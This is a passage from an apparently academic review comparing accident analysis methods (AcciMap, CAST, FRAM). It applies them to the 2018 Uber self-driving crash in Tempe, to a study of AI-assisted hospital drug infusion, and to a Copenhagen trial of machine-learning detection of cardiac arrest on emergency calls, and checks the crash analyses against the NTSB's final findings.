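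The middle of the map covers Uber. Its managers disputed the permits, stopped testing in California, moved the programme and decided to test on public roads while competing to be first with a fully autonomous car. The technical management level contains the design of the automation, the decision to disable City Safety and the choice of eight-hour shifts with one driver.

The lowest levels cover the minutes before the crash. The driver glances at the road intermittently, monitors Uber's display, watches *The Voice* and intervenes too late. The pedestrian is under the influence of drugs and decides to cross the road away from the designated crossing. Some features of the site made her choice understandable. A brick path across the median looked meant for walking, the signs against walking there were small and unlit, and her direct route to a homeless shelter crossed the road at that point.

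An AcciMap has no standard way to mark a factor as contested, so readers who see only the diagram will take a disputed factor as established. Stanton and colleagues' map includes a box labelled "Driver watching The Voice". They note in their timeline that the operator disputed this allegation, but the box looks exactly like the one for the car's speed. They could have marked the dispute by putting a question mark in the box.

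Their account also differs from the preliminary report in saying that there was no roadway lighting. The NTSB found that lighting was present but did not directly illuminate the part of the road where Herzberg crossed. The difference is small, and their advice to improve the lighting still applies.

### From missing standards to the car

One chain of influence on the map starts with missing standards. Stanton and colleagues argue that because ISO and SAE had published none, Uber's engineers designed the automation without technical guidance on suitable interfaces, safety standards or testing regimes. Their system did not alert the driver to obstacles, so nothing drew her attention back to the road when she was looking away. She intervened too late, and the car hit the pedestrian.

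There is strong evidence for the lower half of this chain. The NTSB recorded that the system was not designed to alert the operator, and the car's data show how late she reacted. An alert at the first detection would have given her about six seconds to react instead of less than one.

The upper half is much weaker. The preliminary report does not discuss standards, and whether they would have changed anything depends on what they would have required and whether Uber would have followed them. The company had just left a state rather than apply for a permit that the state's regulators considered compulsory, so it might not have followed a voluntary standard either. Uber's engineers also hardly needed a standard to know that a person watching a screen may miss something on the road. Published guidance could still have helped in other ways, for example by giving Arizona's officials questions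 to ask before they let the cars in.

In many AcciMap chains, the evidence about the last few seconds probably comes from recorders and cameras, while the links near the top depend on the analyst's view of how institutions influence companies. The arrows look the same for both, so the diagram doesn't show this difference. Analysts can also easily add a box for something an organization failed to do. Countless organizations failed to do something that might have helped, so the analyst has to decide which of them could reasonably have acted.

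### Two boxes for the perception software

About 20 of the map's 39 boxes concern institutions, of which 11 are about Uber's managers and engineers and 9 are about governments, regulators, standards bodies and the economic hopes around them. Another 7 describe the driver and the pedestrian, 5 describe objects and places such as the phone and the signs, and 7 describe the car and its automation. Someone else might sort a box or two differently, but people and institutions would still account for about two thirds of the map.

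Two of the 7 boxes about the car describe perception: "Vehicle detects object in road" and "Vehicle classifies object at 3rd attempt". Software that classifies objects normally learns to do so from labelled examples, so these boxes are the place to look for the learned component. The third classification was "bicycle", but Herzberg was on foot, so the software was not just slow to reach the right answer, as the second box implies. The box also leaves out the changing predictions of where she would go. These matter because there is less reason to brake for an object predicted to continue along its own lane than for one predicted to cross.

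The AcciMap has no box for how Uber trained the classifier, how it tested it, or who decided that it was good enough for a public road at night. The closest box, "Design of Uber vehicle automation system", is broad enough to cover all of these but doesn't mention them. AcciMap's rules allow such boxes. If there had been evidence for it, an analyst could have put "classifier tested on few people walking bicycles" at the level of technical management and then asked what led to that. The public evidence in 2018 was a four-page preliminary report with nothing about training, so the lack of detail is partly due to the available evidence rather than the method.

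Stanton and colleagues also explain in their text that City Safety could make the ride erratic if it detected obstacles that were not there, but their map omits this cause. It also omits the similar reason Uber gave the NTSB for not enabling its own emergency braking. A box for either reason would have needed an upward arrow from the equipment's behaviour to the engineers' decision. The engineers expected false alarms, so they removed the protection that the car would need when it missed something real or recognised it too late. This is arguably the most important thing the crash shows about software that is right only some of the time, and an AcciMap can represent it because influence may run in both directions between levels.

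Stanton and colleagues also conflate the two braking systems. They write that the automation activated the emergency brake, which did not respond because Uber's engineers had disabled it. The NTSB distinguishes Volvo's City Safety function from the emergency manoeuvre that Uber's software had determined was needed. The distinction matters when choosing a fix. Switching on City Safety would have given the car a second system, independent of Uber's, to detect obstacles, whereas enabling Uber's own emergency braking would have left the car relying solely on the software that took more than four seconds to determine that it needed to stop.

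### Twenty-one recommendations

Stanton and colleagues list 21 potential recommendations, spread over all eight levels. The top four levels account for ten of them, which mostly repeat three ideas: new standards or laws for vehicle automation, new standards or laws for testing it on the road, and permits for the tests. Under these recommendations, international and national bodies would develop the standards, governments would pass the laws, and regulators would enforce them. The ideas recur because Stanton and colleagues drew recommendations from every level. Some repetition makes sense, since a law that nobody enforces does little, but the list contains fewer separate remedies than its length suggests.

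The recommendations at the lower levels are more specific. Uber should analyse the driver's tasks and workload, test the arrangement in pilot studies, and leave the built-in safety systems on. It should put two drivers in the car with dual controls and have them swap tasks regularly, so that one is always watching the road. City planners should fence off the median where people naturally cross, and drivers should put their phones in the glovebox before setting off. The paper also advises pedestrians to use the designated crossing and avoid impairment from drugs, though this advice is not among the 21 recommendations.

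Having two drivers is the most convincing of these proposals because it deals directly with the conflict between watching the road and using the tablet, and would help whether the operator had been looking at Uber's display or a television programme.

None of the 21 recommendations is to improve or test the software's recognition of pedestrians. A "comprehensive analysis of human and technical risks" might lead Uber to do so, and a good standard for vehicle automation might require it. But the car took 4.7 of its 6 seconds to determine that it had to brake, and the recommendations contain no advice on that delay. The map likewise has only one box for the classifier and shows no causes for it.

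Stanton and colleagues conclude that there is "no single, simple, fix for collisions" and that the whole system has to change. That is reasonable for collisions in general but may be too strong for this one. At 43 mph a car covers about 25 metres in 1.3 seconds. Braking over that distance at 6.5 metres per second squared, the threshold above which Uber counted braking as an emergency manoeuvre, would have cut the impact speed to roughly 15 mph if the brakes had acted at once. People usually survive being hit at that speed. Rasmussen would reply that a programme run in this way would sooner or later have killed someone else in a different way, and he may well be right, but an AcciMap does not show which of 21 changes Uber should make first.

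### Other AcciMaps of AI incidents

AcciMap is a common method in safety research. *The big picture on accident causation* (Salmon, Hulme and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 AcciMap analyses and called AcciMap arguably the most popular accident analysis method in the peer-reviewed literature. The earlier *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us about accident causation* (2019) covers 73 studies published up to July 2018, but only 20 of them used AcciMap, while 43 used HFACS, a method that sorts human and organisational failures into fixed categories. Six used CAST or its parent model, and four used FRAM. Across the 73 studies, analysts found more contributory factors at the lower levels than at the upper ones, which suggests that they may find little to put in the rows for government.

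Very little of this work concerns AI. In 2020, Stanton and Salmon described collisions between automated vehicles and pedestrians as a new area for the method. Read, O'Brien and colleagues (2022) used AcciMap in *Learning lessons for automated vehicle design* to compare automation-related accidents across several kinds of transport. Nobody appears to have published an AcciMap of an AI or automated-vehicle incident between 2024 and 2026, or of an incident involving a language model at any time.

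The closest recent work, *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2024), also analyses the Tempe crash. It starts from Rasmussen's levels and adds a fault tree for management oversight and research on biases in human judgement. The research on biases supplies some of the psychology that an AcciMap lacks. But the analysis relies heavily on biases, such as excessive faith in technical solutions, that an analyst can find in almost any organisation after an accident. Appicharla himself warns that hindsight makes people overestimate what those involved could have foreseen.

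In *Air Accident Analysis with AI*, Fowler, de Oliveira and Cardoso Júnior (2025) use AI to help produce an AcciMap and a CAST analysis of the accident on British Airways flight 5390. In AI safety, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis as being at an early stage. Its examples of methods for analysing single incidents are a causal framework for AI agents, which draws on human-factors research, and Mylius's (2024) fault trees, for which a language model infers possible causes from incident reports.

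## FRAM, and its use on AI in intensive care and emergency calls

A CAST or AcciMap analyst starts from a loss, but a FRAM analyst can start without one, by asking people how they do their everyday work. Researchers in England used FRAM this way in an intensive care unit whose staff wanted to know how automated and autonomous technology could help them give drugs by drip.

Hollnagel introduced FRAM in 2004 as a model of how ordinary activities can amplify one another until a system goes out of control. By 2012 he had turned it into a general method for studying variation in work, whether the results are good or bad.

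### Four principles

Hollnagel based the method on four principles. *FRAM* (2024), a guide for safety staff from ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, sets them out. To illustrate them, suppose that a bus driver who is running late closes the doors as soon as the queue at a stop has boarded, and that a regular passenger, who knows that drivers usually wait a moment, runs up to the bus.

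1. **Success and failure have the same sources.** Closing the doors promptly gets everyone home on time on most days. On the day the passenger's arm is in the way, the driver is doing the same thing.
2. **People adjust approximately.** Time, staff and information are nearly always short, and no procedure covers every situation. The driver judges roughly how long to wait, and the passenger judges roughly how fast to run.
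3. **Outcomes emerge.** The injury comes from two habits that met, and neither the driver nor the door malfunctioned.
4. **Variations resonate.** On a wet evening the bus is later, the driver hurries more and more people run. Each change is small, but together they can have a disproportionate effect.

FRAM borrows the term "resonance" from physics. Soldiers marching in step across a suspension bridge can make it sway more and more, although no single step would do so. Engineers can calculate the frequency at which this happens, but basic FRAM has no equivalent calculation. "Functional resonance" is therefore usually a description of how variations combined, though some analysts assign probability distributions to the activities and simulate the result.

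### Functions and their six aspects

A function is an activity the system needs in order to work, and the analyst names it with a verb, such as "boil water" or "start the infusion". On the diagram each function is a hexagon, with one of six aspects at each corner. A nurse's task of starting a drug infusion might have these:

| Aspect | Meaning | Example for "start the infusion" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What sets the function going | The doctor's order |
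| Output | What the function produces | The drug running at a set rate |
| Precondition | What must be true beforehand | A second nurse has checked the drug |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | A syringe, a pump, a free line into the patient |
| Control | What keeps the function on course | The dose and rate on the prescription |
| Time | When it must happen | Every six hours, for some antibiotics |

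A coupling is a link from one function's output to another function's input, precondition, resource, control or time.

The analysis has four steps:

1. List the functions and describe their aspects.
2. Describe how each function's output varies. The original scheme uses timing (too early, on time, too late, not at all) and precision (precise, acceptable, imprecise).
3. Follow the couplings to see where variations could combine.
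4. Find ways to damp the unwanted variation and strengthen the useful kind.

The result is a model of everything that could vary. To study one situation, such as a particular night shift or an accident, an analyst fills in what did vary on that occasion. Hollnagel calls this an instantiation.

According to ICAO, analysts originally treated technological functions as relatively stable and human functions as varying often and widely. That assumption suits simple devices, but it is a poor starting point for a learned component, whose errors depend on inputs that change from hour to hour.

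### One late prescription

A single coupling is easy to work through by hand. Suppose a doctor normally writes a prescription at 10:00. At 10:15 a second nurse checks the pump's settings against the prescription, and the first nurse starts the infusion. One morning an emergency calls the doctor away, so he tells the first nurse the dose at 10:00 and writes it down at 10:50. The output of "prescribe the drug" is therefore precise but 50 minutes late.

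The late prescription does not delay the infusion, because the nurse starts it on the spoken order. But the written prescription is the control for the check, and at 10:15 it does not exist. The second nurse can only compare the pump with what the first nurse remembers, so the output of the check is on time but imprecise. If the first nurse heard "fifty" when the doctor said "fifteen", both nurses will agree on fifty.

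The patient is in danger only when the nurse mishears and the written prescription is late, because a prescription that arrived on time would reveal the mistake. If the prescription had arrived on time but specified only "fluids", the infusion could still have started at 10:15, at a rate the nurse chose herself.

To reduce this variation, the intensive care unit in the English study was supposed to have two nurses hear any spoken order from a doctor for a high-risk drug.

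### How nurses really manage infusions

*Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Nelson and colleagues, 2020) presents a FRAM model of drug infusions on a 20-bed unit in a teaching hospital in the Midlands. The unit used paper prescriptions and "smart" pumps, which hold a library of drugs with dose limits but do not learn. A team of clinicians and safety specialists met about once a month from September 2018 to May 2019 and identified 38 functions, from ordering a drug to recording that the patient had received it.

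They were looking for the difference between work as imagined and work as done. Work as imagined is the job as managers, designers and the writers of procedures picture it. Work as done is what people actually do, with the staff, time and conflicting instructions they have. On this unit the two differed in several places:

- Nurses sometimes gave a drug before anyone had prescribed it. For example, when a continuous infusion was about to run out and no doctor was free, the nurse would continue it and get the order afterwards.
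- A very sick patient could be on 10 to 20 infusions at once, with too few lines for all of them and drugs that could not share a line. Nurses set priorities, ran some drugs faster than normal to make room for others, and sometimes used a line in poor condition because an urgent drug could not wait.
- The second nurse's check varied from a full independent review to a quick confirmation, and sometimes came after the infusion had started or did not happen at all.

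The checks best show why Furniss and colleagues declined to call such variation an error. One policy required nurses to stay with their own patient, and another required them to leave that patient to check a colleague's infusion, so no nurse could follow both all the time. Nurses resolved the conflict by judging the risk. They checked thoroughly when the colleague was new, the drug was dangerous or the patient was very ill, and briefly when an experienced nurse was giving a low-risk drug.

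Furniss and colleagues left out ordinary failures, such as picking up the wrong syringe, because they thought these would lead the team back to finding and fixing faults. This kept attention on the conflicts, but a hospital could not use the model alone to judge whether infusions were safe. The evidence about work as done also came mainly from discussion with clinicians on the project team, especially one nurse, supplemented by two walkthroughs of the process. Staff can describe their shortcuts far better than a manual can, but they may not notice all of them or mention the embarrassing ones.

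An engineer who knew only the official procedure might build a pump that will not run without a written prescription, which Furniss and colleagues warn could be disastrous in urgent cases. ICAO compares a FRAM function to a line of computer code that runs only if every aspect is present. The nurses on this unit knew when to go ahead without a prescription, but a pump built this way would always wait for one.

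### An insulin pump that learns

The same project considered what would happen if AI ran the pumps. In *Looking at the Safety of AI from a Systems Perspective* (2023), Mark Sujan, a human factors specialist on the project, cites an estimate of up to 237 million medication errors in England each year. Preparing and giving drugs by drip is particularly error-prone.

Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020), in *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, borrowed the car industry's scale of automation, which runs from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full). They placed the smart pumps already in use at level 2, since these could run checks such as identifying the drug and the patient. For level 5, they imagined a 68-year-old patient with diabetes and sepsis who needs insulin. The pump checks barcodes for the patient, nurse, prescription and syringe, then programs itself and starts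 without human confirmation. It monitors blood sugar continuously, learns how this patient responds, and adjusts the insulin rate in advance, within set limits.

Nobody modelled the future pump in FRAM. Sujan, Furniss and colleagues broke the existing task into steps, applied an error-prediction method called SHERPA, mapped the process with the new pump included, and interviewed ten clinicians besides the three on the analysis team. They also found that nurses gave drugs before a prescription existed, so FRAM was not the only source of that finding. The FRAM model still helps interpret their results, because it shows which other activities depend on those the pump would take over.

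**Handover.** When the pump can no longer control the blood sugar, somebody has to take over. Its designers must decide when it should alert someone, whom it should alert, what information it should give and how. An earlier warning gives the nurse more time to prepare but is more likely to be unnecessary. In the scenario, the pump predicts that it will lose control, sounds an alarm and shows the nurse its history and forecast. This is the right behaviour, but it assumes that the pump can detect when it is reaching the limits of what it can control, which may be the hardest part to build.

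The nurse also has to notice errors that the pump does not detect. Sujan, Furniss and colleagues give the example of a pump that fails to detect that a patient with sepsis needs tighter blood sugar control than usual. They propose that the pump should give reasons for its decisions and display an "uncertainty marker" when, for example, its confidence that the patient needs a different dosing scale is only 70%. The marker would help with doubtful cases, but not when the pump was wrong with 95% confidence, and a nurse who had seen it manage many septic patients well would have learned to trust it.

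A nurse who adjusts a patient's insulin every hour knows how much the patient has needed and whether the need is rising. If the pump adjusts the insulin, she has to learn this some other way. On a University of York page, Sujan adds that a nurse who checks a pump also finds out how the patient feels. Many intensive care patients are sedated and could not answer her, though a nurse at the bedside can still see them.

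The second nurse's check illustrates the same difficulty. A flow chart shows it only as a way to catch mistakes, which a barcode reader may well do better, but on the ward it also gave nurses a chance to teach, discuss the treatment and see how a colleague was coping. A hospital that automates the check loses these other benefits unless it provides for them separately. Sujan's chapter reports a small precedent on the unit, where nurses had become worse at calculating doses by hand after the smart pumps began doing it for them.

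Apart from the decline in arithmetic, which was observed, these are forecasts about a hypothetical machine. They show where a hospital should look for trouble, but nobody has yet been able to check how much of it would occur.

### FRAM beside SHERPA

SHERPA (Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach) dates from the nuclear industry of the 1980s. The analyst divides a job into steps and checks each step against a list of possible errors, such as acting too late, checking the wrong object or leaving the step out. For each error, the analyst records the consequences, the conditions that make it more likely and a possible remedy.

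*What kinds of insights do Safety-I and Safety-II approaches provide?* (Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on a different problem: how staff in a 54-bed emergency surgery unit notice that a patient is getting worse after an operation. Both analyses covered nurses' regular checks of vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure.

In the SHERPA table, the failure is that the nurse takes the measurements very late or not at all. The likely reasons are workload, staffing and missing equipment, and the remedies are enough staff and equipment. In the FRAM analysis, the timing varies because the nurse weighs the protocol against other considerations, such as whether the patient is asleep or someone in another bed needs her more.

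The FRAM analysts then traced how the measurements affect later functions. Timely readings help staff call a doctor early. But if nurses often raise the alarm unnecessarily, doctors respond less, which Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues call "cry wolf syndrome". A doctor who is worried about a patient may also ask for more frequent readings and a lower threshold for calling. SHERPA has no natural place for these links between functions, because each row of its table covers a single step.

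The comparison was uneven. The SHERPA analysis drew on four clinicians, while the FRAM analysis drew on 31 interviews and 14 workshops, so some of FRAM's extra insight may have come from talking to more people. A single researcher also applied both methods. SHERPA had the practical advantage of showing clearly which risk each remedy was supposed to reduce. The FRAM workshops produced broader proposals, such as shared workspaces and less hierarchy between junior and senior staff, which a project team may have no power to carry out.

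One FRAM proposal was to use machine learning to predict which patients would deteriorate. This would add another source of alarms to a hospital, and a trial in Copenhagen had already shown that even good alarms might achieve little.

### Cardiac arrest on the telephone

When someone's heart stops at home, the caller often does not know what has happened. A dispatcher who recognises the cardiac arrest can talk the caller through chest compressions until the ambulance arrives. Call centres miss about a quarter of these cases, according to Sujan's chapter, and each minute of delay before a defibrillator shock reduces the chance of survival by 10%.

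A Danish company developed software that turns an emergency call into text and estimates the probability of cardiac arrest every second. On past calls from Copenhagen, it detected 84% of arrests, while dispatchers had detected 75%. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) then tested whether the software helped dispatchers on live calls.

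The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the software flagged a possible cardiac arrest, the system either showed the dispatcher an alert on the main screen or recorded it silently, depending on a random number. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but those who accepted one were to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle at once. The software processed 169,049 calls, and the researchers randomised 5,242 suspected arrests. They excluded most of these afterwards, mainly because no arrest had occurred, and compared the remaining 654.

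| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time until the software suspected an arrest | 1.39 minutes | 1.33 minutes |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time until the dispatcher recognised it | About 1.7 minutes | About 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

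None of the differences was statistically significant. The software performed as well as it had on the recordings. Across all the calls it processed, it detected 85.0% of arrests, while dispatchers detected 77.5%. It was also about 20 seconds faster. Yet dispatchers who saw the alert took about as long to recognise the arrest as those who did not.

### Why a good detector changed so little

The trial's design partly explains this result. Only calls that the software had flagged were eligible, and dispatchers working without alerts already recognised 90.5% of arrests on those calls. If dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition would have risen by 9.5 percentage points, but Blomberg and colleagues had planned a trial large enough to detect a difference of 10. A rough calculation from their counts puts the true effect between 2 points worse and 7 points better, so a modest benefit is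 quite possible. Dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts they saw and done better on calls where the alert was hidden.

More than four out of five of the software's alerts were false. Only 1,110 of the 169,049 calls, about one in 150, were confirmed cardiac arrests of the kind the researchers counted. The software correctly raised no alert on 97.4% of the other calls, but the remaining 2.6% produced more than 4,000 false alerts, compared with about 940 arrests that it caught. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* discusses the same software and points out that it gave dispatchers no reasons for its alerts. They therefore had little basis for telling a correct alert from a false one during a call.

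Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and suggest more training, more confidence in the software and fewer false alarms. Fewer false alarms would help, but it is less clear whether dispatchers should comply more with the existing software. By the trial's figures, obeying every alert would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full emergency response, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That is only 2.7% more ambulances, which may be worthwhile when a life is at stake. But the people who run the ambulance service should decide that, because a dispatcher cannot do so alone in a few seconds.

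Sujan studied the introduction of this software in a UK ambulance service using interviews and an analysis of how call handlers think, not FRAM. Drawing the work as functions, as FRAM does, reveals two more reasons.

The first is what happens after recognition. In the group that saw alerts, dispatchers missed 22 arrests and recognised another 90 but never began instructions for chest compressions. The trial does not explain these 90 calls. Some callers could not reach the patient, and Sujan's interviews suggest that others panic or are afraid to try. Better detection does not help with such calls, so a service that wanted more patients to receive early compressions might gain more by working on them than on detection.

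The second is a coupling that runs from the dispatcher to the software. The software depends on what people say during the call, and the dispatcher's questions largely determine that. Experienced call handlers listen for the patient's breathing in the background. They also rephrase questions, for example by asking whether the patient is gulping for air like a fish out of water. The answer adds useful words to the conversation, while the sound of the breathing is probably lost when the call is converted to text. If dispatchers came to rely on the software and asked fewer questions, it would have less information to use. The trial showed no sign of this, since dispatchers hardly relied on the software, but it would be a risk of the training that Blomberg and colleagues recommend.

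### From ordinary work to an accident

The hospital studies concerned AI that the wards did not yet have. The Copenhagen trial used working software on real calls, but it was designed to measure recognition, not to investigate an accident. This evidence supports using FRAM to anticipate how AI will disturb people's work. It does not establish how well FRAM explains an accident involving AI. The Uber crash, covered in a later section, is a better test of that. Investigators have long used FRAM on accidents without AI. In 2008, Hollnagel and colleagues applied it to Comair flight 5191, which took off from the wrong runway.

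After an accident, the analyst knows what varied and can begin with an instantiation of that day. Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues recommend also building the wider model, because it shows how the system normally works. With a learned component, this requires records of its ordinary outputs, including the many that led to nothing. The Copenhagen system stored the time of every alert, whether or not dispatchers accepted it. If a patient had died after a dispatcher ignored a correct alert, an investigator would have needed that full log, and not just the recording of the call, to see that most of the alerts on that screen had been false.

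## The Uber crash under all three methods, checked against the final investigation

Stanton and colleagues analysed the Tempe crash with eight methods, including CAST, AcciMap and FRAM, and scored the methods against one another. They had little information beyond the preliminary report and news coverage. The NTSB finished its final report in November 2019, after examining Uber's data and policies and interviewing staff. The final report contains enough new facts to check both the analyses and the scores.

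### The crash in CAST and in FRAM

The CAST analysis is a hierarchy with flaws at every level:

- **International context.** There were no standards for safe vehicle automation, and Volvo had let Uber's engineers switch off City Safety.
- **Federal and state government.** Neither had rules on assessing the risks of automated vehicles or testing them safely.
- **Industry associations.** SAE had no standard for testing on the road.
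- **Local government.** The city had built the misleading path across the median and put up the small, unlit sign.
- **Uber.** Its training did not guard against operators using their phones or against engineers disabling City Safety.
- **The road and the car.** The pedestrian did not obey the sign. The car misclassified her at first, gave the operator no warning and did not brake.

Much of this also appears on the AcciMap, since the same analysts used the same facts. CAST normally also explains why each controller acted as it did, but that explanation is missing here. Stanton and colleagues describe a second stage of CAST in which the analyst looks closely at key people, but their written account of the crash gives only the flaws. It leaves out what Uber's engineers assumed about the operator's attention when they left emergency braking to her, and what she assumed about the car. Without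 these assumptions, which CAST calls process models, the comparison tested only a reduced version of the method.

The FRAM analysis has 13 functions, and 7 of them fell short of what safe operation required. The pedestrian did not read the sign, find a safe place to cross or check for traffic. The software had trouble classifying her, did not warn the driver and could not brake in an emergency. The driver did not watch the road well enough or take control in time.

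All of these functions belong to the driver, the car or the pedestrian. The engineers' decision about the brakes appears only as the reason one function could not work. Stanton and colleagues list the omission of government and regulators as a weakness of FRAM, but the method does not require it. The analysts ended the diagram at the car, although "approve the tests" and "check that operators watch the road" would both qualify as functions.

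They also used the hexagons mainly to record what went wrong. Hollnagel would have wanted to know how operators watched the road on an ordinary night, and how often the software changed its classification of an object without causing harm. Almost nothing about Uber's routine testing was public in 2018, so an outsider may not have been able to do a proper FRAM analysis.

### How AcciMap came first

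Stanton and colleagues scored the methods on four sets of criteria. The first two are how many of Rasmussen's six system levels a method covers and how many of his seven tenets of accident causation it can represent. The third has seven methodological criteria, including reliability (whether different analysts reach the same result) and validity (whether the method finds the real causes). The fourth has six practical criteria, such as the time, training and tools an analyst needs.

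| Criteria | AcciMap | CAST | FRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| System levels covered | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Rasmussen's tenets covered | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Methodological criteria | Joint best, with fault tree analysis | Lower | Lower |
| Practical criteria | Best of the eight | Lower | Lower |

AcciMap covered every tenet except the migration of performance from safe to unsafe over time, which a static map cannot show. Based on these results, Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap, together with the Actor Map, for investigating road collisions.

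Half of this comparison favoured AcciMap, because the levels and the tenets come from Rasmussen's 1997 paper, as does AcciMap itself. CAST, which also draws on Rasmussen's work, did fairly well, while FRAM scored lowest on the tenets. Criteria taken from Hollnagel might instead include whether a method describes successful everyday work, or whether it shows how a delay in one activity affects the next. FRAM would probably come first on those criteria and AcciMap near the bottom. Stanton and colleagues concede that "perhaps it is no surprise" that AcciMap does well on the tenets.

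They also assigned the ratings themselves. For the practical criteria, they relied on their expertise and on having just carried out the eight analyses, and people who have drawn many AcciMaps will find AcciMap easy to use. But there is some evidence against simple favouritism, since Stanton co-created EAST-BL, a losing method that maps networks of tasks, people and information. The ratings for system levels describe what each method typically covers rather than what it produced on this crash, so FRAM got credit for four levels even though their FRAM analysis had nothing above the people and objects on the road.

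For AI incidents, the larger problem is that the study was meant to find a method for investigating road accidents. Britain has investigation branches for air, sea and rail accidents but had none for roads, where about 1,700 people a year were dying, and the study was part of a project to develop one. The researchers chose the Uber crash because the new body's method would have to work for both manual and automated cars. They considered the collision "very similar" to an ordinary car hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. None of the criteria measures whether a method can explain what software did, let alone software that learned from data. AcciMap may well be the right choice for a road investigation branch, but the scores give very little reason to choose it for AI.

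Stanton and colleagues defend ranking AcciMap first by pointing out that comparisons in outdoor recreation, defence, rail and road freight also favoured it. They acknowledge its weaknesses, including the lack of a built-in classification scheme. To show migration over time, AcciMap would need an addition such as causal loop diagrams, which some CAST analysts already use. They also concede that most of the eight methods have little or no evidence on reliability and validity, which they call arguably the most important methodological criteria. This weakens the ranking more than they acknowledge, because first place on methodology does not mean much if nobody knows whether two analysts would draw the same map or whether the map shows the real causes.

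### The last 5.6 seconds

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, one of the documents supporting the final report, explains how Uber's software predicted where objects would go. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and usually gave it a goal typical of its class. For example, it would expect a vehicle in a lane to continue along that lane. It then combined the goal with the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, to predict a path.

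The car's own data show what happened to Elaine Herzberg in this process as she walked steadily across the road:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, changing several times | Standing still or moving along the left lane, by turns |
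| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software registers an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

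The wrong classifications did so much damage because of two rules in the surrounding software. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its tracking history, so each change erased the earlier positions that showed Herzberg was moving. The software then predicted that she would stay where she was, until her classification stayed the same long enough for it to predict that she would travel along the road. Before the emergency, it never predicted that she would cross in front of the car.

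Under the other rule, the software could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing at a crosswalk, but not in the middle of a block. It could still have predicted the path of someone crossing mid-block from their speed, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

The NTSB attributes this to her crossing where there was no crosswalk. That explains why the software assigned her no goal but not why it misclassified her, since the NTSB also says it could identify pedestrians elsewhere on the road. The classifier was the part of the car most likely to have learned its behaviour from data, but after a 20-month investigation it was also the part explained most briefly. Neither report describes the examples it was trained on or says how often it mistook people pushing bicycles for something else. The final report says only that identifying objects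 is hard for any automated driving system.

### Suppressed braking and a late alert

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very sudden increase in braking. It then delayed its response for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real, which also gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no need. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If braking within the limits could still prevent the crash after the delay, the car would brake. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, but it would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

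In Tempe the delay used up one of the last 1.2 seconds, but removing it might not have helped much by itself. The software could increase braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking. By a rough calculation, if the car had started braking within that limit when the emergency began, it would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. The four seconds of wrong predictions before the emergency mattered more than the delay. Uber later removed the delay, quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could increase, and let the software keep an object's history when it reclassified the object. In its own simulation of a crash it already knew about, run on data from that crash, Uber reported that the revised software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

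All three analyses record that the car gave no warning. An alert triggered when the software recognized an emergency would have come 1.2 seconds before impact at the earliest. The software first detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact, but it did not treat her as a danger then, and a car that warned its operator about every object it detected would sound alerts almost constantly. A useful earlier warning would have required better predictions or a second system.

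The second system was City Safety. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, it would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. The simulated car avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other 3. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, also drove a real car of the same model at a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

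Stanton and colleagues wrote that Uber's engineers had disabled City Safety because it might react to false obstacles. According to the NTSB, Uber and Volvo said it was disabled because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Uber added the one-second delay to its own software because it worried about false alarms. The difference matters because the conflict between the two systems had an engineering solution. After the crash, Uber and Volvo changed the frequency of Uber's radars and agreed on priorities for the brakes.

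### The operator and her employer

Records from Uber and the streaming company leave little doubt about what the operator was doing. Her account streamed a television show throughout the drive. She had told investigators that she was attending to Uber's tablet, but its data show no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash. She was looking down towards where she had put her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

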